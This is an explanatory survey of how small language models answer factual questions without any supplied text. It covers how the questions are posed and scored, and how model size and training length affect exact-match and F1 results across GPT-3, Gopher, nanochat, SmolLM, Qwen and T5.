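# Closed-book question answering in small language models: how model size and training length affect zero-shot answers

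## What closed-book questions test and how answers are scored

Closed-book question answering tests a language model's factual knowledge. The model receives a question such as "Who was president of the United States when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor?" and must answer from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, without consulting any text. Small models, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters, often score close to zero when given only the question. Larger models, or models trained on more text, answer a substantial share correctly.

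A small model may score near zero because it doesn't know the facts, because it learned some of them but failed to produce them, or because it gave passable answers that received no credit under the scoring rule. Telling these cases apart depends on how the testers posed the questions, which answers they accepted, and how they counted the amount of training.

### One question in several forms

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the closed-book task by analogy with exams. In a closed-book test the model must answer without outside text, which an open-book test allows. In an open-book test, the Pearl Harbor question would come with a paragraph about December 1941. A search program may have picked that paragraph, and it may not contain the answer. If the paragraph is certain to contain the answer, researchers usually call the task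 reading comprehension, which is easier because the model only has to find the right words.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, classifies prompts by how many solved examples they include. A zero-shot prompt contains the Pearl Harbor question and at most a written instruction, such as "Answer the question." A few-shot prompt first shows some solved examples ("Who wrote Hamlet?" with "William Shakespeare", "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima") and then asks the Pearl Harbor question. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, and they treated a single example as a separate, one-shot setting. All these prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged. In fine-tuning, experimenters change the parameters by training the model further on thousands of questions with their answers, and then ask the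 Pearl Harbor question by itself, so the input can look just like a zero-shot prompt.

The solved examples show that the answer should be a short name, not an essay, but they contain nothing about Pearl Harbor. Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form of answer the tester wants. The problem is worse for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It treats a bare question as the opening of a document, which might plausibly continue with a second question.

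One way round this is to turn the question into an unfinished sentence, as Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) did for their own small base models in *LMEnt*. In their format, the example would read "When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the president of the United States was", and the answer is the natural continuation.

Published comparisons do not always use the same form of prompt for every model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gave 15 solved examples to every model in two open families, GPT-Neo and OPT, but none to the much larger GPT-3, because long prompts to GPT-3 cost too much. Prompt form therefore varies along with model size, and the lack of examples probably puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

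### Where the questions come from

Five question sets recur in this research, and a score on one does not translate into a score on another.

Natural Questions consists of Google searches. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period, and showed each one to an annotator with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. Annotators marked a short answer or a yes or no for only 36% of the queries. Closed-book tests use a subset from Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), who, in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, kept only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and discarded the pages. That left 3,610 test questions, such as "What does the zip in zip code stand for?"

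WebQuestions is smaller, with 2,032 test questions. They come from Google's search suggestions, and the answers come from Freebase, a database of facts. A typical question is "What airport is closer to downtown Houston?"

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 96,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. The questions average 14 words and often combine several clues. For example, one asks for the title of a 1961 commando film and mentions the wartime campaign in the Aegean that inspired it. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the typical answer is a name or a common term.

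*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a database that records facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The questions cover 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and each relation has its own question template. The paper measures how well known each subject is by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The set deliberately includes obscure subjects, so a low overall score is partly a product of its design.

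SQuAD was not designed for closed-book use. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write questions about it and highlight the answers. Without the paragraph, some of the questions don't make sense, such as one that asks "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide". Only about a third of the answers are proper names, and others are phrases such as "to avoid trivialization", which a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word without the text. A poor closed-book score on SQuAD is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

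Lee and colleagues divide question datasets by whether the people asking already knew the answers. Those who asked the questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions wanted to find out the answers, while those who wrote the questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD already knew them and included hints. Lee and colleagues were concerned with how this affects search systems, but it plausibly matters for closed-book answering too. A trivia question with three clues gives a model three chances to connect with something from training, whereas the hints in a SQuAD question mostly refer to a paragraph the model isn't shown.

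### Exact match and F1

The two usual measures come from Rajpurkar and colleagues. Before any comparison, the scoring program normalizes both the model's answer and the accepted answers. In the version that Roberts and colleagues describe, it puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Exact match (EM) is then all or nothing:

EM = 100 × (questions where the model's answer equals an accepted answer) ÷ (all questions)

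F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the accepted answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the accepted answer)

Word order does not affect F1. If a question has several accepted answers, the program takes the highest F1 among them and then averages over questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses a looser rule for PopQA, counting an output as correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. The two rules can give very different scores, as a few cases show (with lengths counted after normalization).

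| Accepted answer | Model's output | EM | F1 | Correct if found anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin D. Roosevelt | Roosevelt | 0 | 2 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5 | No |
| Tungsten | A 30-word reply that includes "tungsten" once | 0 | 2 ÷ (30 + 1) ≈ 0.06 | Yes |
| Franklin D. Roosevelt | Harry Truman | 0 | 0 | No |
| Franklin D. Roosevelt | Theodore Roosevelt | 0 | 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4 | No |

The tungsten reply may be a good answer, but it scores close to zero under F1 and gets full marks under the looser rule. The choice of rule can therefore decide the result for a model that gives rambling answers. The looser rule is also flawed, because it counts an output as correct even if it lists five presidents, including Roosevelt.

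"Harry Truman" is wrong but a sensible mistake, since he was an American president in the same decade, yet it scores zero, just as gibberish does. None of these rules gives credit for progress from gibberish to a plausible wrong answer. The last row is also a reason to be cautious about small positive F1 scores, because the wrong Roosevelt scores nearly as high as the right one's surname alone.

Scores depend heavily on the list of accepted answers. Joshi and colleagues accept Wikipedia's aliases for a name, so "Roosevelt" would score 1 on exact match if it were on the list. Natural Questions is stricter about spelling, but its usual closed-book version requires only one of several correct answers, so "Ringo Starr" is enough for a question about the members of the Beatles. Roberts and colleagues also report a harder version, in which the model must give every answer that some annotator listed,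 and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Both measures are still used. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports them for current models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, with the passages included. It also uses a judge to audit individual answers from the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How many rejected answers were really wrong

Roberts and colleagues checked exact match by hand, reading 150 answers to Natural Questions that it had marked wrong. The answers came from T5, a Google model they had fine-tuned to answer questions. Only 93 of the 150, or 62%, were plainly wrong. In 20 cases T5 gave the right answer in other words, such as the full name of the actress Kate Mulgrew. In another 20 the answer key was incomplete. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles, T5 named a launch complex at Kennedy Space Center, but the key listed only "florida".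 The remaining 17 questions, such as who "is" the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, had no definite answer without a date or a source document.

Roberts and colleagues then recomputed the score, counting the first two groups as correct and leaving out the questions that nobody could answer. The score rose to 57.8, from the mid-thirties under exact match. For example, if exact match accepts 36 of 100 answers, about 17 of the 64 it rejects are actually right and about 7 belong to unanswerable questions, so the corrected score is 53 out of 93, or 57%.

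That correction is large, but it does not carry over to a small model that scores 1%. The rejected answers came from a large model that had been trained in the format and had learned many facts, and such a model's "errors" will include many near misses. Applying the same proportions to a model at 1% would put its true score at about 31%, a figure nobody should accept without reading the outputs. The sample is also small, and the share of rejected answers that were actually right (27%) is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

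The correction probably also differs between question sets. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers on TriviaQA from an older system that read passages. They found only 3 valid answers missing from the key and 3 errors in the key. Another 12 answers were partly right ("Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars"). Aliases seem to remove much of the problem, though the two checks involved very different systems.

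### There is no 25%

Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that scores 25% hasn't shown that it knows any of the answers. Free-answer questions have no comparable chance level because there is no list to pick from. Guessing can still score above zero when a text is supplied. Rajpurkar and colleagues got 1.3% exact match on SQuAD by choosing random phrases from the passage, and on TriviaQA a random choice among the subjects of the Wikipedia pages provided with each question got nearly 13%. Neither figure applies to closed-book questions, which come without a text.

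A low score on free answers can be informative. A score of 1% on the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions means 36 correct answers, with a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so it is clearly different from zero. On a four-option test of the same length, a score of 26% would be indistinguishable from guessing, which averages 25%.

Some questions need a baseline above zero, though. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models often give the most common answer for a relation, such as "red" for a colour, and that a person's name can reveal their nationality. On questions like these, a model's score counts as knowledge of the particular fact only if it is higher than the score from always giving the most common answer.

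### Parameters, tokens, steps and compute

Researchers describe the size of a model by its number of parameters and the length of its training by tokens or by steps. In one training step the model processes a batch of text and the training program updates the parameters once. Tokens processed are therefore batch size times steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates the cost of training, in arithmetic operations, as

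compute ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × steps = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token to make the prediction, and four more to work out the corrections.

The parameter count in this formula leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and mark their positions. This matters a lot for small models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of open models of the same name, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for studying how models change with size and training. The smallest has only about 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, so the largest is about 600 times its size by the formula's count, compared with about 170 times by the sizes in the models' names.

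Steps are the most treacherous unit, because the batch can be any size the developers like.

| Training run | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, every size | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | about 300 billion |
| GPT-3 family, 125 million parameters | about 0.5 million | about 600,000 | 300 billion |
| GPT-3 family, 175 billion parameters | about 3.2 million | about 94,000 | 300 billion |
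| LMEnt, one pass over its text | 32,648 | about 110,000 | 3.6 billion |

The same step number can correspond to very different amounts of training text in different models. At step 110,000, an LMEnt model has processed 3.6 billion tokens, which a Pythia model processes in about 1,717 steps. Biderman and colleagues saved a copy of each Pythia model every 1,000 steps, so a Pythia model reaches that total before its second regular checkpoint. Even within the GPT-3 family, the smallest model in the table took over six times as many steps as the largest to process the same amount of text.

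Tokens are a better unit, but different models split text into tokens differently, and repeated text is counted each time. The longest LMEnt runs processed 21.6 billion tokens by going over the same 3.6 billion six times. Compute figures leave out even more. By the formula, training LMEnt's 170-million-parameter model for six passes over the text takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about the same as training its 1-billion-parameter model for one pass.

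## Scores of models of different sizes

OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Brown and colleagues tested every model zero-shot on three closed-book question sets, putting "Q:" before each question and "A:" after it for the model to continue. The scores, from 2020, are percentages of exact matches.

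| Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.15 | 0.64 | 1.77 |
| 350 million | 7.61 | 1.75 | 3.20 |
| 760 million | 14.0 | 2.71 | 4.33 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 4.40 | 4.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 31.3 | 6.01 | 7.92 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 5.79 | 7.73 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 7.84 | 8.22 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 |

Even the smallest model answers 23 of 3,610 questions correctly on Natural Questions, a score of 0.64% with a sampling error of about 0.13 points.

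The size at which GPT-3 seems to start scoring well above zero depends on the question set. On TriviaQA, it passes 10% correct somewhere between 350 and 760 million parameters. On the other two sets, the 13-billion-parameter model still scores below 10%, and only the largest model passes that mark. The apparent threshold is therefore at least 17 times larger on those two sets, although the models, their training and the scoring rule are the same for all three.

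Brown and colleagues wrote that scores grew very smoothly with model size on all three datasets, and suggested that larger models absorb more knowledge. The table mostly supports this. Scores on Natural Questions and WebQuestions dip between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but only by about 0.2 points, which is within sampling error.

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rises 1,400-fold, while the score rises 23-fold on Natural Questions, 15-fold on TriviaQA and 8-fold on WebQuestions. On average, ten times the parameters multiplied the score by about 2.7, 2.4 and 1.9 respectively. Natural Questions scores look flattest among the smallest models, despite growing fastest in proportion, mainly because they start so low that doubling them adds only a point or two. OpenAI had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so how scores change between those sizes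 is unknown, but the overall rise is smaller than the trend among the smaller models would predict.

### From 44 million to 280 billion parameters

DeepMind's Gopher family covers a wider range of sizes. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested six of its models, with 44 million, 117 million, 400 million, 1 billion, 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022). DeepMind had trained each model on 300 billion tokens of the same corpus. Every prompt included 15 solved examples.

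One paper reports that smaller models' closed-book scores on FEVER and StrategyQA fluctuated around a random baseline, even with 15 examples. In FEVER, the model assigns one of three labels to a factual claim. In StrategyQA, it answers yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, such as whether a sloth could watch an entire episode of Scrubs underwater. If the labels are equally common, guessing scores 33% on FEVER and 50% on StrategyQA, and even the 280-billion-parameter model scored only 44.5% and 61.0%. A small model that does no better than guessing on these tasks may still know a fair number of single facts.

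On Natural Questions, the largest model scored 21.7% by exact match when it gave one randomly sampled answer. The same model with the same prompt scored 25.8% when Lazaridou and colleagues sampled 200 answers and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This four-point difference comes entirely from how they chose the answer, and is as large as some differences between neighbouring model sizes in the GPT-3 table.

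The team also gave the models paragraphs found with Google Search, generated several answers from each paragraph and selected among them. With that help, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the closed-book 280-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. So a 1-billion-parameter model can extract an answer from a text and give it in an acceptable form, at least after 15 demonstrations. A more recent experiment produced a very different result for slightly smaller models.

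### Questions with answers in the training text

The GPT-3 and Gopher scores do not show whether a model missed a question because it failed to learn the fact or because the fact was never in its training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) address this in *NanoKnow* by using models trained on a public corpus. The models were built with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source package for building a small ChatGPT-style model from scratch in around 8,000 lines of code. The basic version costs about $100 to train (Willison, *nanochat*).

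The corpus is a sample of about 97 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each question, Gu and colleagues ran a keyword search, kept the top 100 documents, and searched those for an exact match to an accepted answer. Because a match can be a coincidence, they gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, the match with up to 256 words on either side and asked whether the passage answered the question.

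That last check removes questions such as who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. The accepted answer is Rihanna, and the search had found her name in a passage about Icelandic musicians. A question about the last time anyone was on the moon passed because a document stated that nobody had walked there since December 1972.

Of the 3,610 Natural Questions, 73.9% had a matching string and 66.2%, or about 2,390, passed the final check. Gu and colleagues call the questions that passed "supported". A search limited to 100 documents could miss some answers, but there is little sign that it did. Karpathy's own 1.9-billion-parameter model answered only 0.8% of the unsupported questions, compared with 19.6% of the supported ones, or about 13% of the whole set.

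The experiment used eight public checkpoints from various developers, in three sizes. The scores below are for the supported part of Natural Questions, and all prompts are zero-shot. Gu and colleagues call their main measure exact match, but it is the looser rule, which accepts an answer found anywhere in the output. They also had another model, Qwen3-14B, judge each answer.

| Parameters | Checkpoints | Closed-book, answer found in output | Closed-book, judged correct | With answer passage, answer found in output |
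|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 3 | 0.3–0.4% | 0.5–1.4% | 2.1–2.8% |
| 1.9 billion | 2 | 19.6–19.8% | 22.4–22.6% | 46.8–51.6% |
| 2.2 billion | 3 | 23.9–25.0% | 27.1–28.3% | 47.9–50.3% |

The models answer almost none of the closed-book questions correctly at 561 million parameters and a fifth of them at 1.9 billion, which looks like a threshold. GPT-3's score rose much more gradually over a similar range of sizes, from 2.7% at 760 million parameters to 6.0% at 2.7 billion.

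Two of the eight checkpoints are probably copies of the same model, so the eight are not independent trials. These two 2.2-billion-parameter models were uploaded under different names but have identical scores on all five string-matching tests that Gu and colleagues ran across the two question sets.

### With the answer in front of them

The last column of the table shows the scores when Gu and colleagues gave each model about 200 words from the training corpus, centred on the answer. The larger models then answered about half of the questions. The 561-million-parameter models still failed on more than 97%, so their low scores in the first row may not be due only to missing knowledge.

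The same thing happened on SQuAD, where the experimenters could supply the paragraph each question was written about. On its supported questions, the three smallest models scored 4–9% and the larger ones 67–72%. A model that can't find an answer in a paragraph it has just been given would presumably score near zero on closed-book questions too, however many facts its parameters held. The three smallest models' closed-book scores are therefore very weak evidence of how much they know.

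Gu and colleagues conclude instead that smaller models benefit more from supplied passages. By the judge's verdicts, a passage multiplied scores on Natural Questions by 2.4 on average at 561 million parameters and by 1.9 at 2.2 billion. However, the smaller models gained only about 1 percentage point, while the larger ones gained about 25. The smaller models' scores were so close to zero that the ratio is a poor guide to how much they gained.

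The experiment also divided the supported questions into four groups by how many documents contained a verified answer: 1–5, 6–20, 21–50, and 51 or more (the search stopped at 100). Most questions fell into the first two groups. For the 1.9- and 2.2-billion-parameter models, closed-book accuracy more than doubled from the first group to the last. Accuracy rose less steeply when the passage was supplied, especially on SQuAD. The 561-million-parameter models showed no such pattern, and Gu and colleagues suggest that a model of that size lacks the capacity to memorise the information.

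The data can't support that explanation, though it may be right. A score of 0.3–0.4% on 2,390 questions means seven to ten correct answers per model, which is too few to show a trend when spread over four groups. The models also failed when the passage was supplied, and a lack of room for facts can't explain that failure.

### Four times the size, thirty times the training

The nanochat models probably differ in amount of training as well as size. The package's standard recipe for a 561-million-parameter model uses 20 training tokens per parameter. Hugging Face's *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025) documents one such run, which processed 11.2 billion tokens in 21,400 steps. Gu and colleagues did not test this model, but the three smallest of their eight probably had about the same amount of training. At the same ratio, the 1.9-billion-parameter models would have trained on about 38 billion tokens.

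Karpathy trained the 2.2-billion-parameter model for longer. According to pankajmathur's *nanochat-d34-finetuned*, which describes one of the eight checkpoints, the model was trained on 88.7 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter. So the largest models have four times as many parameters as the smallest, but were probably trained on eight times as many tokens, with about 31 times as much compute.

The difference in training tokens also affects what "supported" means. The corpus holds roughly 100 billion tokens, so training on 11.2 billion covers about one document in nine. If an answer occurs in five documents, the chance that this training includes at least one of them is about 45%. If it occurs in only one, the chance is 11%, compared with almost 90% for the 2.2-billion-parameter model. Many "supported" questions in the rarest group may therefore be about facts absent from the text the smallest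 models were trained on.

These are not base models either. After the main training, the nanochat recipe adds a "mid-training" stage on conversations, multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems, then a shorter round of fine-tuning for chat. In *nanochat-d20*, sampathchanda provides weights for one of the three smallest models, saved after the chat stage. The checkpoint that pankajmathur describes also went through both stages. The names of the other two 2.2-billion-parameter models indicate fine-tuning too, but their makers may have used different data.

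The Hugging Face run suggests that chat tuning, or how a chat model is tested, matters a lot at this size. Before tuning, the 561-million-parameter model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It scored 10.7% on Jeopardy quiz clues, 51.2% on facts from Wikidata and 23.9% on SQuAD, a reading task. Gu and colleagues' chat-tuned models of the same size scored below 9% on SQuAD. The Hugging Face results come from different prompts, probably with solved examples, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the 23.9% score shows that a model with 561 million parameters can sometimes find answers in a passage.

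A second comparison within the same run supports this. ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice science questions, mostly with four options. The base model answered about 65% correctly, or 53% on a scale that sets guessing at zero. After chat tuning, it answered 33% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The two tests may have posed the questions differently, and the drop need not mean that the model forgot any science. The 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 72% after its chat tuning, so whatever caused the low score at 561 million parameters did not have the same effect at the larger size.

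### Current small models

Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters now do far better than nanochat's smallest. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) tested six open base models from two families, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Every prompt included four solved examples, replies were limited to 24 tokens, and the scoring again followed the looser rule. The token figures in the table are calculated from their compute estimates, using the formula of six operations per parameter per token.

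| Model | Training tokens (approx.) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4 trillion | 26.9 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 20.4 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 38.4 | 17.4 | 14.8 | 27.8 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 37.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 25.4 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 11 trillion | 56.5 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 27.2 |
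| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 18 trillion | 44.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 34.6 |

None of these models scores near zero on any of the four sets. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scores 8.7% on Natural Questions, which is well above zero because the margins of error are about two points or less.

The scores in this table are not directly comparable with GPT-3's, so the difference between them does not measure progress since 2020. SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters scores 17.4% on WebQuestions, above the 14.4% of the largest GPT-3, which has almost 500 times as many parameters. But SmolLM2 was given four examples and scored by the looser rule, while GPT-3 was given no examples and scored more strictly. SmolLM2 was also trained on about 13 times as much text. With 64 examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 41.5%.

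Within each family, larger models score higher on every set. The Qwen2.5 models show the effect of size more clearly because they were trained on similar numbers of tokens. Their score on Natural Questions rises from 8.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 21.1% at 3 billion, with most of the gain coming by 1.5 billion.

Comparisons across model families don't isolate the effect of size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model is larger than the smallest SmolLM2 and took about six times the compute to train, yet it scores 6.5 points lower on TriviaQA. The two are level on Natural Questions. At 3 billion parameters, SmolLM3 is 12 points ahead of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA but 7 points behind on WebQuestions. Differences in training text are the most likely reason, since a corpus with more code, mathematics or Chinese has less room for English trivia, but these scores alone can't confirm this.

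Ponkshe and colleagues also trained their own models, called QueryLM, on a single corpus of educational web text. The training text contained search queries and results so that the models would learn to look facts up. When tested without search, the models had to answer from facts stored in their parameters, and they had probably stored fewer facts than ordinary models trained with the same compute.

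| QueryLM size | Tokens processed (billions) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 10.6 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 44.0 | 25.9 | 9.5 |
| 3.3 billion | 99.8 | 31.3 | 10.8 |

Training tokens rise in step with parameters in this series, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from size and how much from longer training. A comparison with SmolLM2 gives a rough idea. At around 400 million parameters, SmolLM2 used about 280 times as much compute as QueryLM and scored roughly twice as high on both question sets. But the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM matched that SmolLM2 model, within the margins of error, with about a twentieth of its compute. Extra parameters seem to have raised the score with much less compute than extra tokens did, although the two projects also used different text. The QueryLM sizes exclude a set of embeddings that roughly doubles the stored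 parameters of the two smaller models, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well those models score for their size.

Ponkshe and colleagues built the smallest QueryLM on a nanochat design and trained it with slightly less compute than the 561-million-parameter run that Hugging Face documents. Given four examples, the base model answered 4.3% of Natural Questions correctly. That is more than ten times the rate of the three smallest models in NanoKnow, even though Gu and colleagues tested those only on questions with answers in their training corpus. QueryLM's extra embeddings and different training text may explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that a model of this size and amount of training can probably score at least 1%.

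## Whether a near-zero score means missing knowledge or failure to answer

The smallest nanochat models mostly failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so their closed-book scores are poor evidence of what they had learned. A model can score zero on a question for four reasons. It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it. It may also retrieve the fact but reply in the wrong form, for example by continuing to write after the answer, or answer correctly in words that the scoring program rejects.

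A question from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate all four: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The correct answer is "Oasis", and each of the invented replies below would score zero under exact match.

| Cause | Possible reply | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never stored | "The Beatles" | The model also fails to complete "Oasis played their first gig at the", even with helpful text before it |
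| Stored but not retrieved | "The Beatles" | The model completes that sentence with "Boardwalk club" |
| Wrong form | "Oasis. Which famous band played their last gig at" | After a few solved examples, the model replies "Oasis" |
| Rejected by the scorer | "The Gallagher brothers' band" | A person or a second model reads the reply and accepts it |

A model that never stored a fact and one that stored it but can't retrieve it may both give the same wrong answer, such as "The Beatles", so reading the output isn't enough to tell them apart. Problems with answer format or scoring are easier to detect.

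### Solved examples and looser scoring

Solved examples only demonstrate the answer format, so if they raise a model's score, the model must already have stored some answers that it failed to give without them. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on Natural Questions with no examples, with one and with 64. The table gives exact match scores for four of the eight model sizes.

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 64 examples |
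|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 1.19 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.40 | 5.43 | 9.72 |
| 13 billion | 7.84 | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| 175 billion | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

At all eight sizes, models scored two to three times as high with 64 examples as with none, so the zero-shot test missed about half or more of what each model could answer. But these missed answers explain little of the gap between sizes, because the largest model scored 23 times as high as the smallest without examples and still 17 times as high with them.

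The smallest model may know more than its 1.72% score suggests, because small models may also make poor use of examples. In another OpenAI test, where models had to predict the last word of a passage, solved fill-in-the-blank examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

Changing the scoring rule can reveal correct answers in replies that run on. In *CCQA*, Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) call exact match "overly harsh" for zero-shot tests. They accept an answer found anywhere in the reply, but limit the reply's length. That rule would accept the Oasis reply that runs on into a second question, but not "The Gallagher brothers' band", which a reader would have to recognise as correct. Even a language model acting as judge accepted at most 1.4% of the smallest nanochat models' closed-book answers, so strict scoring was not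 the main reason for their low scores.

### Completing a sentence from the source

Telling whether a model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it requires a prompt that makes retrieval as easy as possible. Giving the model an unfinished sentence to complete helps, especially if the prompt includes the text that came before that sentence in the source.

Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer begins, typically about 100 words. A second version replaced the last, unfinished sentence with a question. Each model made eight attempts at each version, and a fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable attempts at either version were right. To count as known, the fact had to pass the same test on four questions asked without the article. Two of these followed the article's order (where did Oasis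 first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

By this measure, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. In larger models, a larger share of the errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. These failures reached 40% of all facts when the models answered without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

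Both figures probably overstate the failures they measure. A small model can fail to complete a sentence for reasons other than missing knowledge, so 85% is better read as an upper limit. Retrieval failures look more common than they are because a model needs only one success out of two to be credited with storing a fact, but four out of four to be credited with knowing it. A model that passed each question 80% of the time, independently, would pass all four only 41% of the time.

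The multiple-choice results are firmer evidence that retrieval can fail. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. When they chose from a list, nine found the reversed questions easier than the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models had evidently learned the link between the two names but had trouble producing one of them.

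Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it had been trained on. They further trained BART, a Facebook model with about 400 million parameters, on 547 Wikipedia passages. BART could then fill in 66% of the answers when they were blanked out of the passages. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about most of the passages and tested it on 306 questions about other passages in the set. Human readers accepted only 7% of its answers, compared with 5% for a BART without the extra training on the passages. Models trained on invented biographies can also store facts that they fail to retrieve when questioned.

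When Wang and colleagues trained BART to write out the relevant passage before answering, its accuracy rose from 7% to 12%, so the model had stored some facts that the plain question didn't retrieve. They also repeated the blank-filling test after ordinary fine-tuning on questions, and BART restored 2% of the answers, down from 66%. It may have lost the facts or only the habit of completing passages, but either way a wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact beforehand.

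### One answer or a thousand

A model may also encode a fact too weakly to produce it in a single answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three chat-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they picked the most likely token at each step. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, at least one was correct for 44.3% of the questions.

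Repeated sampling is thus a finer measure than a single answer, but a model that names enough manufacturers will eventually name the right one by luck. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these rankings could be due to chance, especially where the model had produced only a few different wrong answers.

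One question in *Inside-Out* asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The classifier ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes a related pattern, in which the correct answer is often among the top-ranked tokens even when the model replies "unsure". However, the three models in *Inside-Out* are many times larger than the ones that score near zero, so finding hidden knowledge in them doesn't show that a model with 100 million parameters has it too.

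### Fine-tuning and repeated questions

In 2020, fine-tuning seemed to show that fairly small models knew a great deal. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 at four sizes on the training questions that come with each question set. They got these exact match scores on the test questions:

| T5 parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
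| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |

On Natural Questions, the largest fine-tuned T5 model has 50 times the parameters of the smallest but scores only 1.26 times as high. Over a similar range, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, GPT-3's zero-shot score rose ninefold. In percentage points, though, the gains are close, at 6.7 for T5 and 5.2 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning seems to have added a similar amount, more than 20 points, to every T5 model's score.

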